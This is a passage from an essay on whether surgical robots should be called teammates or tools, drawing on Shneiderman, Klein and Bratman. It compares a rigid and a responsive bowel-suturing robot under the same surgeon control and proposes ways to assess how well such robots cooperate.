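Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, rejects this vocabulary. In an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, published as *Hitting the Books*, he objects that human teammates are very different from computers. He doubts that designers can deliver the perfect partner the word suggests, and thinks users may feel misled. He prefers "tele-bots", which suggests devices under human control.

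Shneiderman has two further reasons. The first is that only humans are legally and morally liable. For the second, Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports that he cites the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who thought the idea of a teammate encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do well. A designer who thinks of a suturing robot as a teammate might give it a name and a friendly voice, but a precise display of the tension on the thread would help the surgeon more.

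The point about responsibility is correct, but it does not settle the matter, because calling a robot a teammate does not make it liable.

A better reason to avoid the word is that it can mislead people. If a surgeon is about to sew dying tissue, a competent human assistant will probably speak up, so the assistant's silence is some evidence that the tissue is healthy. A robot that cannot sense blood supply will be silent whether or not the tissue is healthy, and a surgeon who thinks of it as a teammate may take its silence for agreement. Sullins similarly warns that users can credit a system with more ethical agency than it has. According to Strategic Finance, the information researcher Lionel Robert lists mistaken usage among the problems that arise when people treat human-like robots as peers or teammates.

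Calling a surgical robot a "tool" can mislead designers. Nobody expects a scalpel to give warnings or hand over its work in an orderly way, so a designer who thinks of the robot as an advanced scalpel may neglect both.

The two sides agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Klein and colleagues offered their list partly as "cautionary tales about the ways that technology can disrupt rather than support coordination", and Shneiderman also wants machines that people can predict and control. The University of Maryland HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* describes his framework, in which a system can combine high human control with high automation. That is another reason to distrust a single continuum, on which more of one always means less of the other.

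There is still real disagreement over whether machines should negotiate with people about goals, one of Klein and colleagues' challenges. For the suturing robot, a limited version seems reasonable and would be useful whatever the robot is called. The robot could object to an instruction that would leave a wide gap between stitches and propose an alternative, as long as the surgeon could overrule it.

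Researchers could test whether calling a surgical robot a teammate does harm in itself. They could introduce the same robot to some surgeons as a teammate and to others as a tool, then compare how many errors each group missed while the robot was silent.

### Two robots under equal control

One can separate cooperation from control by imagining two versions of the bowel-suturing robot. Both sew joins of 20 stitches, need approval to move a stitch by more than one millimetre, and display each correction four seconds before making it. The same surgeon has trained equally long on each, and the same pedal stops either one. In tests with planted errors, she stopped each robot in time in 58 of 60 cases, and the finished joins were equally sound. As far as these tests can show, she has the same control over both.

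The robots differ in how they respond to her:

| Situation | Rigid robot | Responsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| She wants a stitch slightly further from the edge | She rejects the whole plan, and the robot takes 90 seconds to scan the tissue and make a new one | She moves the stitch on the screen, and the robot adjusts the others in 5 seconds |
| She has made the same change three times | It proposes the original distance again | It offers to use her distance for the remaining stitches |
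| Its camera loses sight of a marker | It stops and displays an error code | It stops and shows which marker is hidden and where to move the tissue |
| She wants to sew the last two stitches herself | She has to stop it and cut the thread | It finishes the previous stitch and leaves her enough thread |

If the surgeon changes four stitches, she waits six minutes for the rigid robot and 20 seconds for the responsive one. With the rigid robot, she will still stop a dangerous stitch, but she may start to accept safe stitches that she could have improved, because each change means waiting another 90 seconds. Her judgement then protects the patient from errors but contributes little else to the join.

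The responsive robot therefore builds on the surgeon's contribution and helps her when it needs something from her. The rigid robot treats each change as an interruption and leaves her to work out what it needs. In Bratman's terms, the responsive robot comes closer to mutual responsiveness and support. In Klein and colleagues' terms, it is easier to redirect and shares more common ground with her. She can decide what kind of join she wants with either robot, so the power to set ends does not distinguish them.

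The responsive robot is more convenient for the surgeon, and it also benefits the patient, who spends less time under anaesthesia and whose surgeon has more attention for the rest of the operation. But cooperation can be convenient and still poor. A third robot might never need the surgeon's help and require only that she press a button to approve each plan. It would be very easy to use, but she would contribute almost nothing and would gradually lose the skill to contribute more.

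An assessor could compare real robots in the same way, after confirming that the surgeon controls each of them. Recordings would show how long she spends serving the robot, how many of her changes last, and how often she abandons a change because it takes too long. These measures need interpretation, because a surgeon who makes few changes may be discouraged or may think the plan is good. The assessor should therefore show her some of the stitches afterwards and ask whether she would have moved them.

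The responsive robot also has a weakness that the rigid one lacks. If the surgeon misjudges the edge of the tissue and moves three stitches to the wrong place, the robot will offer to repeat her mistake along the rest of the row. Researchers should therefore plant errors in the surgeon's instructions as well as in the robot's actions, and check whether the robot warns her or does as she asked.
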